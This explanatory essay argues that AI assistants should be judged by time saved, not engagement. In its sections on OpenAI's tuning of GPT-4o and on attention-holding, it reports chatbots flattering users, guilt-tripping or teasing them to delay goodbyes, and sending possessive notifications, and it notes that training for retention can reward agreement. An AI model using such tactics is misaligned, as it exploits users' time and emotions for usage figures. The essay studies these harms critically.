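# Measuring whether an AI assistant saves its users' time or captures their attention

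## What engagement metrics record and why they mislead for assistants

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that answers a person's requests or carries out tasks for them, usually through conversation. Many assistants now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor over many steps. People use assistants to write letters, fix software and understand lab results, and some use them for company.

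There are two broad ways to judge how well an assistant serves its users: by how much they use it, and by how much of their time it frees. Measures of use are called engagement metrics, and the makers of assistants adopted them from websites, search engines and social media. The measures relevant to freeing time are harder to observe. They include the time from wanting something done to having a usable result (intention-to-outcome time), the effort that the assistant's questions require (clarification burden), and the number of unnecessary interruptions.

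Measures of engagement and of time saved can give opposite results. An assistant that completes a tax form in a single exchange may save the user a whole evening but will add almost nothing to the usage figures.

### What the metrics count and what companies do with them

Time spent is how many minutes a person is active in the product. Messages per session is the average number of messages a person sends in one sitting, which requires a rule for when a sitting ends. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) defines a Bing session as starting with the first query and ending after 30 minutes of inactivity. Daily and weekly active users are the distinct people who used the product at least once in a day or a week, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who chats for hours. Retention, or return visits, is the share of people who come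 back within a set period. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on the assistant Meta AI, counts new users as retained if they are active between eight and fourteen days after their first active day.

Most of the appeal of these figures is that they all come from server logs within days, cover every user, and don't require anyone to find out what those users wanted.

Companies use engagement metrics for at least three kinds of decision. The most routine is choosing between versions of a product in an A/B test, where the company shows each version to a different random group of users and keeps the one with the better numbers.

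Companies also use engagement metrics to train models. They cannot train a model directly on next week's visits, because training needs a score for each reply, and that score must respond smoothly to small changes in the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in live use, describes substitute models that provide these scores. One predicts which reply people will prefer, and others, trained on real usage data, predict how users will behave. The developers rely mostly on the preference model because the behavioural data stay noisy even after heavy filtering. The Meta AI team instead compared thumbs up, thumbs down and "Love" reactions, found that Love reactions had the strongest positive correlation with retention, and trained a reward model to predict them.

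The Information reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, and that OpenAI's leaders had told investors they expected 2.75 billion by 2030. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that this and weak sales had raised internal worries about paying for its infrastructure. User counts thus remain a headline figure for the company and its investors. A user count does not reward longer sessions, but it does not measure what those users got done either.

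### Long sessions and the Bing fault

An hour watched on a film service is roughly an hour of what the customer paid for, but much of an hour spent with an assistant is time the user would rather save. Suppose the log records two hours of use for each of three people. An engineer finishes a program that would otherwise have taken two days. An office worker explains the same spreadsheet problem eleven times and gives up. A third person, who meant to ask one question before bed, is still talking at one in the morning.

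*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the third kind of session. It studied the conversations of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, and estimated how much of the conversation remained after each message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This is a correlation in an unusual group of users, so it cannot show that the romantic messages made the conversations longer, but it does show that some very long sessions are the kind a responsible company would least want more of.

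The office worker's session has a well-documented counterpart in web search. Kohavi and his co-authors ran controlled experiments at Microsoft, where Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, the search engine's share of all queries and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug caused Bing to show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and people clicked on advertisements more because the ads looked better beside the bad results.

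Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An increase in sessions per user is probably good, since satisfied people come back, but an increase in queries per session is probably bad, because it suggests that people have to work harder for an answer. A fall in queries per session is ambiguous, since people may have given up. They recommended minimising queries per session on the condition that people complete their tasks, and never using total queries alone as the criterion for an experiment.

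The same arithmetic applies to assistants, with messages in place of queries. Suppose a person needs ten letters a month. One assistant produces a good letter after two messages, while another misreads the request and takes nine. The person would send 20 messages a month to the first assistant or 90 to the second, so a company that chose between them by message volume would keep the second.

Bing's bug was an accident, and its engineers removed it. An organisation that treats such a number as its goal and works on it for years is more worrying. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure is useful because it normally moves together with something people care about, but there are usually many ways to raise it, and only some of them also raise the thing people care about.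 People under pressure to raise the measure find the easiest ways. Training can have the same result, because it adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score, with no access to the purpose behind the score. Improving a measure without improving what it should track is called gaming, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

### Return visits as a repair

Using return visits to replace session length, which is unreliable, assumes that people come back to things because those things do them good. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of their criterion for Bing. Their reasoning is sound for a search engine, because dissatisfied users can switch to another one.

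Experiments on social media give reason to doubt this. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time offline, some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to roughly the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the comparison group did.

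A larger follow-up, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), reports two randomised experiments run before the 2020 election. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with leaving for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations.

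These effects are small, and users do value Facebook. In the 2018 study, the median participant wanted to be paid about $100 to give it up for four weeks. But the experiments show that an hour a day of voluntary, habitual use, which any engagement metric would record as a success, can coexist with slightly lower well-being. The size of the effect does not transfer to assistants, because a social feed is a different product.

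*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which the researchers adjusted AI models' internal activity to increase or decrease their relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, yet their signs of attachment grew, as did their intention to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A retention figure would have captured people's wish to return, but not whether they were better off.

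Training for retention also has a shortcut, which is flattery. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trained chatbots on different blends of conversational signals and predicted how likely users were to return. Rewarding only agreement with the user achieved 95% of the full blend's improvement in predicted retention. Rewarding longer messages from users increased signs of distress and prolonged rumination. Real users might behave differently, since a model predicted the retention, but OpenAI did use flattery as a shortcut to return visits in 2025.

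### OpenAI's tuning of ChatGPT

The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI began systematically tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues found this controversial and asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

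That month the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. From many candidate versions, it picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety and compared them in an A/B test on live users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and objected that it did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and within two days the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI's engineers concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. They went back to a version from March, but chief executive Sam Altman described even that one as too sycophantic.

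*Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage on how GPT-4o became so popular. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People liked the model far more as a result, but prerelease versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

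In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," the company wrote, giving the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user is elsewhere. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the same statement, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

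The first half of this departs from usual practice in consumer software, and it is right about assistants. The second half keeps the measure on which HH had done so well three months earlier. OpenAI also said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but the statement does not specify them. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. None of this contradicts the August statement, in which OpenAI rejected time and clicks as measures but not daily users.

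OpenAI also had its own evidence that heavy use was not a sign of benefit. It had worked with MIT researchers to follow 981 people through a month of daily ChatGPT use, and the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, because people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

### Ways a chatbot can hold attention

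The clearest experiments on attention-holding concern companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye, using 200 farewells per app. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then announcing that it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

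The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
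| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A teaser: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

After every manipulative reply, people stayed longer, sent more messages and wrote more words than after the plain goodbye, and the teaser increased all three by a very large factor. Curiosity explained the teaser's effect, and anger explained part of the extra messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app altogether, so, as at Bing, the short-term metric rose while the long-term prospects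 got worse. The participants were paid and had not used the chatbot before, and people with a long attachment to a companion may well react differently, perhaps with more guilt.

General-purpose assistants have used teasers too. In March 2026 OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce endings such as "you'll never believe", according to a summary of the release notes by the news aggregator Particle.news. Users on Reddit and elsewhere had complained that these endings were there to drive engagement.

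A gentler tactic is to end every reply with a question, and another is to message users who have not written. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found both in interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared diary entries or chat excerpts. One participant said that her companion had something else to ask every time she spoke. Another was visiting her boyfriend in his city when her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. The sample is small and was recruited largely through online communities, so it can't show how common this is. But several participants had formed these relationships with ordinary assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the behaviour is not limited to specialist apps.

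Some closing questions are legitimate, because an assistant sometimes needs an answer to do the work properly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a tactic as an engagement hook if it serves to prolong the conversation, draw the person back later or deepen emotional dependence further than the person's request called for. Hooks are one of nine behaviours in their test of 26 language models, which draws on real messages that people sent to ChatGPT and uses another AI model to judge the replies. In the September 2026 results, Grok-4.7 violated 13.8% of all checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. These rates combine all nine behaviours, and the most frequent violations across the models concerned behaviours other than hooks, such as failing to disclose being an AI. The test scores only what a model writes in reply to a user. The code of conduct behind it also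 prohibits excessive notifications, but Huang and colleagues did not measure them because a judge cannot detect them from a reply.

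## Intention-to-outcome time: what is timed and how

Intention-to-outcome time is how long people need to get a result they can use. Measuring it is the alternative to counting how much they use an assistant. It requires deciding when to start timing, when to stop, and which of the minutes in between count as time the person had to spend.

### When the clock starts

Ideally, timing would start when a person first wants something done, but logs don't record that moment. Someone may put off an insurance claim for two weeks because the form looks unpleasant. An assistant that removes this reluctance helps them, but no company can measure how much time it saves them.

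The first message usually stands in for the moment the intention forms, because it has a timestamp. But the company's server receives the message only after the person has written it, so a request that took three minutes to write is logged at least three minutes after the intention formed. The app on the person's device could record when typing began, but not the time they spent thinking or looking for a document beforehand.

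Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the tasks themselves. *Evaluating Web Search Using Task Completion Time* (Xu and Mease, 2009) compared two Google search algorithms on 100 questions that people had recently struggled to answer online, such as which governor of Washington State had served the shortest term in the past century. Participants read a question, clicked one button to start searching and another when they had finished. The clicks give each task a clear start and end, but the tasks are somewhat less realistic because a person who receives a ready-made question doesn't have to work out what they want, which can be a large part of the work with an assistant.

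A third option is to start the clock when both sides have agreed on the goal. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, define this point for customer-service calls, using AI models to score each turn of the conversation. Their measure of agreement is

convergence = similarity of intention and action × confirmation

where the similarity is at most 1, and the confirmation is 1 if the customer agrees, 0.5 if the customer does not react and −1 if the customer objects. "Goal Time" is the number of turns until convergence first exceeds a threshold, for example 0.7. With that threshold, a customer's silence can never count as agreement, because the product cannot then exceed 0.5. Two further measures cover what follows. "Turn Count Efficiency" counts the turns from setting the goal to fulfilling it, and "Time Efficiency" measures the same stretch in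 seconds, divided into speech and pauses. Both compare the result with a benchmark for the type of task.

Timing from the later starting point makes an assistant that is slow to understand look more efficient than it is. Suppose an assistant takes eight turns to understand that a customer wants a refund, not a replacement, and two more to arrange the refund. Its turn efficiency is two, which is excellent, and only Goal Time includes the other eight turns. Reporting the two parts separately is still useful, because a long first part suggests poor understanding and a long second part suggests slow execution.

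An AI model should also locate these points consistently. Krzemińska and colleagues had three models each score 15 recorded calls, split into 552 segments, four times. They calculated how much of the variation in a score came from real differences between segments rather than from the model changing its answer between runs (1 means perfectly repeatable). For Goal Time, the values were 0.97 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.73 for GPT-4o audio. For the length of pauses, they were 0.39, 1.00 and 0.91, respectively. Only 31 of the 213 measures in the study met the criteria for reliability. Current models may well be more consistent than these three, but a model can also give the same wrong score every time. For a text assistant, timestamps can supply the times, so the model only has to judge when the goal was agreed and when it was met.

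### When the clock stops

The easiest stopping point to record is the assistant's announcement that it has finished. But this lets the system under test decide when the clock stops, and stopping it too early is one of the simplest ways to score well without saving anyone time. A better stopping point is the user's acceptance, but most users just copy the text and close the window without saying they accept it. The best is the moment when the result proves usable, which for a hotel booking may be three weeks later, when the guest checks in. Logs show how that turned out only if something goes wrong and the user comes back to complain.

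Search engines have long faced a version of this problem, because they record which result a person clicks on but not whether the page helped. A popular rule treats a click as satisfying if the person stays on the page for about 30 seconds or more. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) describe and question this rule in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. With such a rule, a company can compute a time to success. In a talk on the website of VWO, a company that sells A/B-testing software, the speaker said Bing tracked how long people took to reach a successful click, with lower being better, and counted a click as successful if the person did not return within 20 seconds. Both thresholds are conventions, and switching from one to the other would change the measured success of the same searches.

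Neither rule works for a person who gets the answer without clicking on anything. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016), a paper on how Bing evaluates its metrics, gives the example of someone who searches for the time in Rome, reads it at the top of the results page and leaves. Under the 30-second rule, this search counts as a failure. If an organisation made the rule its goal, a feature that answers more questions on the results page could appear to make search worse.

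Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, estimated how common such searches are. They sampled Google queries that people had followed with no click and no further query within 24 hours, and judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the United States, the share that could have been answered was 31.8% on computers and 54.8% on phones. The lowest share was 19.0%, on computers in Japan. These are upper bounds because they assume an ideal results page. From the pages Google actually returned, the researchers judged that an average of 56% of the answerable queries on computers, and 70% on phones, had clearly or possibly been answered. They could not check with the people who had typed the queries.

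Searchers also stop for reasons other than satisfaction. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they had abandoned their searches and found that one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction. Machmouchi's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes abandoned results pages as one of the main situations that are hard for Bing to interpret.

This problem is worse for assistants, because nearly every answer appears on the page and needs no click. A person who stops replying after receiving a draft letter may have found it perfect, or so bad that they decided to write it themselves. A company can reduce the ambiguity by treating the stop as provisional and restarting the clock if the person returns to the same task within a set period, perhaps a day for a letter and several weeks for a trip. Evidence that the result lasted, such as a software change that stays in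 place or a booking that nobody has to amend, is better than silence where it is available.

Tasks that end in giving up need to be analyzed separately. Xu and Mease told participants to continue until they believed they had found the answer or thought a typical user would give up, so the finishing times include both outcomes. A system that makes people give up quickly will have short times. As with queries per session at Bing, a low number is good only if people complete their tasks.

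### Elapsed time and attended time

Elapsed time is everything between the start and the stop. Attended time is the part of it in which the person must give the task attention. It consists of:

- writing the request,
- answering the assistant's questions,
- reading what it produces,
- checking the result,
- repairing mistakes, and
- waiting that the person cannot use for anything else.

The saving is then

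time saved = time without the assistant − attended time with it

for a result of the same quality. The first term is something that did not happen, and estimating it is a subject in its own right. The second did happen and can in principle be measured.

For example, suppose a person would need 50 minutes to book a trip alone. With the assistant, they spend 3 minutes writing the request, 2 answering a question about dates, 4 waiting while unable to do anything else, and 6 checking the booking. Attended time is 3 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 15 minutes, so the assistant saves 50 − 15 = 35 minutes.

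Now suppose that the agent also works for 40 minutes while the person cooks dinner. The table shows what a server log would record if it ran from when the request arrived to when the booking was delivered.

| Part of the booking | Minutes | Attended | Inside the server log's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 3 | Yes | No |
| Answering the question about dates | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting that the person cannot use | 4 | Yes | Yes |
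| Agent works while the person cooks | 40 | No | Yes |
| Checking the booking | 6 | Yes | No |

Elapsed time is 55 minutes, longer than booking the trip alone, but the person still gains 35 minutes for other things. The log records 46 minutes, including 40 that took none of the person's time, and omits 9 of the 15 minutes the person spent on the task. A company that relied on the log would try to make the agent faster, when making checking easier might help the user more.

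Elapsed time still matters when there is a deadline. If the fare rises in half an hour, or the traveller is standing on a platform after missing a connection, saving 35 attended minutes helps little. Studies should therefore report both elapsed and attended time, as separate numbers.

The formula also applies to failures. If the person checks the booking, finds it useless and starts again alone, they have spent 15 + 50 = 65 minutes, which is 15 more than if they had not used the assistant. For an assistant that succeeds with probability p, the average saving in this example is 35p − 15(1 − p) = 50p − 15 minutes, which is positive only if p is above 30%. This assumes that checking catches every failure. A wrong date discovered at the airport would waste far more than 15 minutes. Timing only completed tasks leaves failures out of the average, which makes an unreliable assistant look better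 than it is.

Attended time is harder to observe than elapsed time because attention doesn't generate timestamps. Asking people afterwards how long they spent is a poor substitute for timing them. *Taking Search to Task* (2023), a paper on evaluating search by the tasks people are trying to complete, separates actual from perceived completion time and notes that the two can differ because of factors such as how much attention the task demands. It also separates time from effort, which it measures by counting actions such as searches, clicks or turns of dialogue. Two assistants could each take 15 minutes of a person's time while one demanded three times as many decisions.

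Comparing assistants requires care even when the timing is good, because some people are much faster than others. In the search experiment, Xu and Mease estimated that times varied slightly more between people than between tasks. They analysed the logarithm of the time so that a few very long searches wouldn't dominate, and found that one algorithm was about 17% slower. The 95% interval was wide, from 4% to 33%, mainly because each person had used only one of the two algorithms, so they recommended that every participant use both. The same advice applies to assistants, with different tasks for each one so that people don't repeat a problem they have already solved.

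### Why waiting is not free time

The least certain entry in the trip example is the 4 minutes of unusable waiting. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies waits of up to a few minutes, which it calls micro-waits, and gives good reason not to count all of an agent's working time as free time for the user.

The researchers first interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who regularly use agents. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions, although this often felt like wasted time and they could not always follow what it was doing. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. The main difficulty was not knowing how long a wait would last. One participant said it might be five seconds or an hour.

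The researchers then tested Sidecar, a second chat window beside an AI agent's main one, with 16 people from a large technology company. Sidecar lists decisions that the agent has made without instructions from the user, suggests directions to explore and answers questions about the work, but it cannot change the work. Half of the participants made short promotional videos with an AI video generator, and the other half built small web applications with a coding agent. Each person did two tasks of around 15 minutes, one with the ordinary interface and one with Sidecar, in varying order.

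The study recorded 119 waits. The median wait was 76 seconds with the ordinary interface and 72 seconds with Sidecar, so the 4 unusable minutes in the trip example would equal about three such waits. With the ordinary interface, people spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs, where they answered a manager's questions, shopped for a gift, looked at lunch menus and texted their partners. Ten of the 16 people were not quite happy with how they had used the time, and six described a second interruption, when they had to leave the side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. Pu and colleagues describe this as monitoring two things at once, and contrast it with the usual picture of an interruption, in which attention moves from one task to the other and back.

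With Sidecar, the share of waiting time that participants spent in other tabs fell to 13%. On seven-point scales, the median rating for drifting attention fell from 6 to 3, and the rating for progress during the wait rose from 2 to 5. But mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Some participants found that suggestions came too quickly or reached too far ahead, and they were still thinking about one when the next appeared.

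Sidecar turns idle minutes into work on the task, so by the definition of attended time it doesn't reduce the burden of waiting. That work may or may not help later. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, which could save a round of repairs. But each task lasted around 15 minutes with either interface, so the study cannot show whether people would have finished sooner. One participant felt that the wait went by much more quickly with Sidecar, although the waits were about equally long. The sample was small and technically experienced, and participants worked on assigned tasks in a single session. Five of them mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

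The study suggests that a wait is usable to the extent that it is long, predictable and free of possible demands. If an agent says it needs an hour and will send a notification at the end, the person can use most of that hour. They can use much less of the wait if the agent may finish or ask something at any moment, even if it runs for just as long. Forecasts would help, but Pu and colleagues found an AI model's predictions of wait length too inaccurate to use. A company also cannot infer usable time from screen activity alone. One participant stayed in the agent's tab while looking at a phone, and others left the tab but kept checking back. Where the usable share is unknown, it seems best to calculate time saved twice, once counting all the waiting as attended and once counting none of it, and to report both.

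### When less time is not better

Everything so far assumes that people want to spend less time on the task. Xu and Mease tested this by asking for a satisfaction rating after each search, because a better search engine might lead people to spend longer on some tasks. Across 5,756 searches, longer times went with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.42), and when they averaged the results for each task the correlation was about −0.85. Comparing the two algorithms on the same task was more telling. Where users took longer with one algorithm, they also tended to be less satisfied with it (−0.44). This justifies timing people who are looking up facts, but it would be sensible to repeat the check for each other kind of task before timing it.

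Satisfaction is not a sufficient check on learning, because effort that helps people learn can be unpleasant. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment which shows that the choice of what to time matters a lot. In it, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. Then, without AI help, they all judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of them flawed. One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group, called Engage-to-Unlock, started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor and got one that would write text for them only when their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For the fourth group, the researchers copied the unlocking times from the third group, regardless of what each person had written.

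| Group | Writing (minutes) | Judging passages (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Unlocked by the person's own draft | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
| Unlocked on a copied schedule | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 |

If the clock stops when the essay is finished, people took 4.77 minutes longer with Engage-to-Unlock than with the ordinary chatbot. If it stops after the second task, the difference disappears, because Engage-to-Unlock users judged the passages 4.80 minutes faster, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. They also reported more effort and copied less of their essays from the chatbot (27% against 47%). Su and colleagues suggest that the ordinary chatbot postponed some of the thinking rather than removing it. People wrote no faster with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, though the suggested 20 minutes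 for each task may have influenced how long they took.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the person's own engagement matters, as opposed to the delay. The fourth group wrote for about as long as the third and was 2.88 minutes slower at judging passages, but the researchers recruited it separately, and a timer fault prevented the scheduled unlocking for 14 of its 94 members. The study also did not test what people remembered later or whether they wrote better essays afterwards. A measure of learning would need to test performance without the assistant some time after the session. Attended time could then be reported as the time taken to reach a given level of skill, but minimising it alone would favour an assistant that does the student's homework.

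Writing for its own sake is a clearer exception. A person who keeps a diary or writes a poem for a friend doesn't want to be spared the writing. One test for such tasks is whether the person would be glad to have the finished result immediately. Almost everyone would be with a tax return, and almost nobody with a diary entry. For many tasks the answer depends on the person, since some travellers enjoy an evening of comparing hotels and others dread it. Their requests in the log may be identical, so an assistant would have to learn the preference from the person.

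Intention-to-outcome time has no end point when someone talks to an assistant for company, because there is no outcome separate from the conversation. If a lonely person enjoys an hour of talking, it makes no sense to count that hour as time lost. But the trials of relationship-seeking models showed that the hour isn't evidence of benefit either. Evaluators should leave these conversations out of any average of time saved and judge them by how people fare over weeks or months.

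## Estimating the time saved against a world without the assistant

Calculating time saved requires a counterfactual, which is how long the task would have taken without the assistant. Once a person has written a letter with an assistant, nobody can observe how long they would have needed to write it alone. Having them write it again alone does not help, because they already know what the letter should say.

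Any error in this estimate carries over in full to the time saved. If the person booking the trip would have needed 25 minutes alone instead of 50, the saving falls from 35 minutes to 10. Timing their attended minutes to the second would not reveal the mistake.

Researchers and companies estimate the time an assistant saves in four ways. They run randomised trials, ask users, credit a fixed number of minutes to each use of a feature, or have an AI model estimate from transcripts how long the work would have taken without the assistant. Only trials include people doing comparable work without the assistant, which also makes them slow and expensive.

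### Trials with software developers

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign the assistant to some people or tasks and not others. With enough of them, the two groups are alike on average, so the time taken by the group without the assistant can be used to estimate how long the other group would have taken without it. This gives an average saving, which is a poor guide to the saving on any particular task.

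The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that attracted attention because AI appeared to slow people down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real pieces of work, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

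change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a value of −50% would mean that AI halves the time.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. The raw average times differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

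The times in this trial are also self-reported. Developers recorded how long they worked on each task, and the researchers had screen recordings of many of the tasks as a check. Reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell longer tasks from shorter ones fairly well, even though they were wrong about whether AI helped.

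In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the slowdown was partly due to the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and to the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. A newcomer to a small project might well have saved time with the same tools.

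Those tools are now old, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
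| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but a bigger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out a task like that excludes an 18-hour saving from the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant.

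Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how much time a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. This problem of separating elapsed from attended time affects only the tasks done with AI. METR thinks the new estimates are likely a lower bound on the speed-up and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is best read as a finding about expert developers using the tools of early 2025.

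A study can get around this reluctance by giving every participant an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same model-training script run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time, which is close to attended time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

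Nobody in this pilot had to give up AI, so it avoids the main flaw of the second trial. But it measures only how much time people save by changing models. To estimate the time saved over having no assistant, METR would also need to know how Opus 4.6 compares with none. The pilot also covers only one task, which suits AI well because a computer can measure the outcome.

### Office work

Programmers are easy to study because their work leaves detailed records, but most people who use an assistant at work use it for emails, documents and meetings. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs, and has run large trials of it with customers.

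*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, some of whom received Copilot at random. The researchers measured what people did in the office programs rather than relying on their impressions. Workers with Copilot completed some core tasks in less time. They replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster, so they do not seem to have saved time by ignoring their mail. Copilot significantly reduced meeting time at some firms and significantly increased it at an equal number. An average over all the firms would hide this difference, and a firm considering Copilot could not use that average to predict how its own meeting time would change.

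*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Immorlica, 2025) describes the Copilot experiment at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024, which asked firms to keep the random assignment for six months. Workers without Copilot could still use ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of adding Copilot to the tools they already had. If the comparison group was saving time with other AI tools, that difference understates the effect of AI as a whole.

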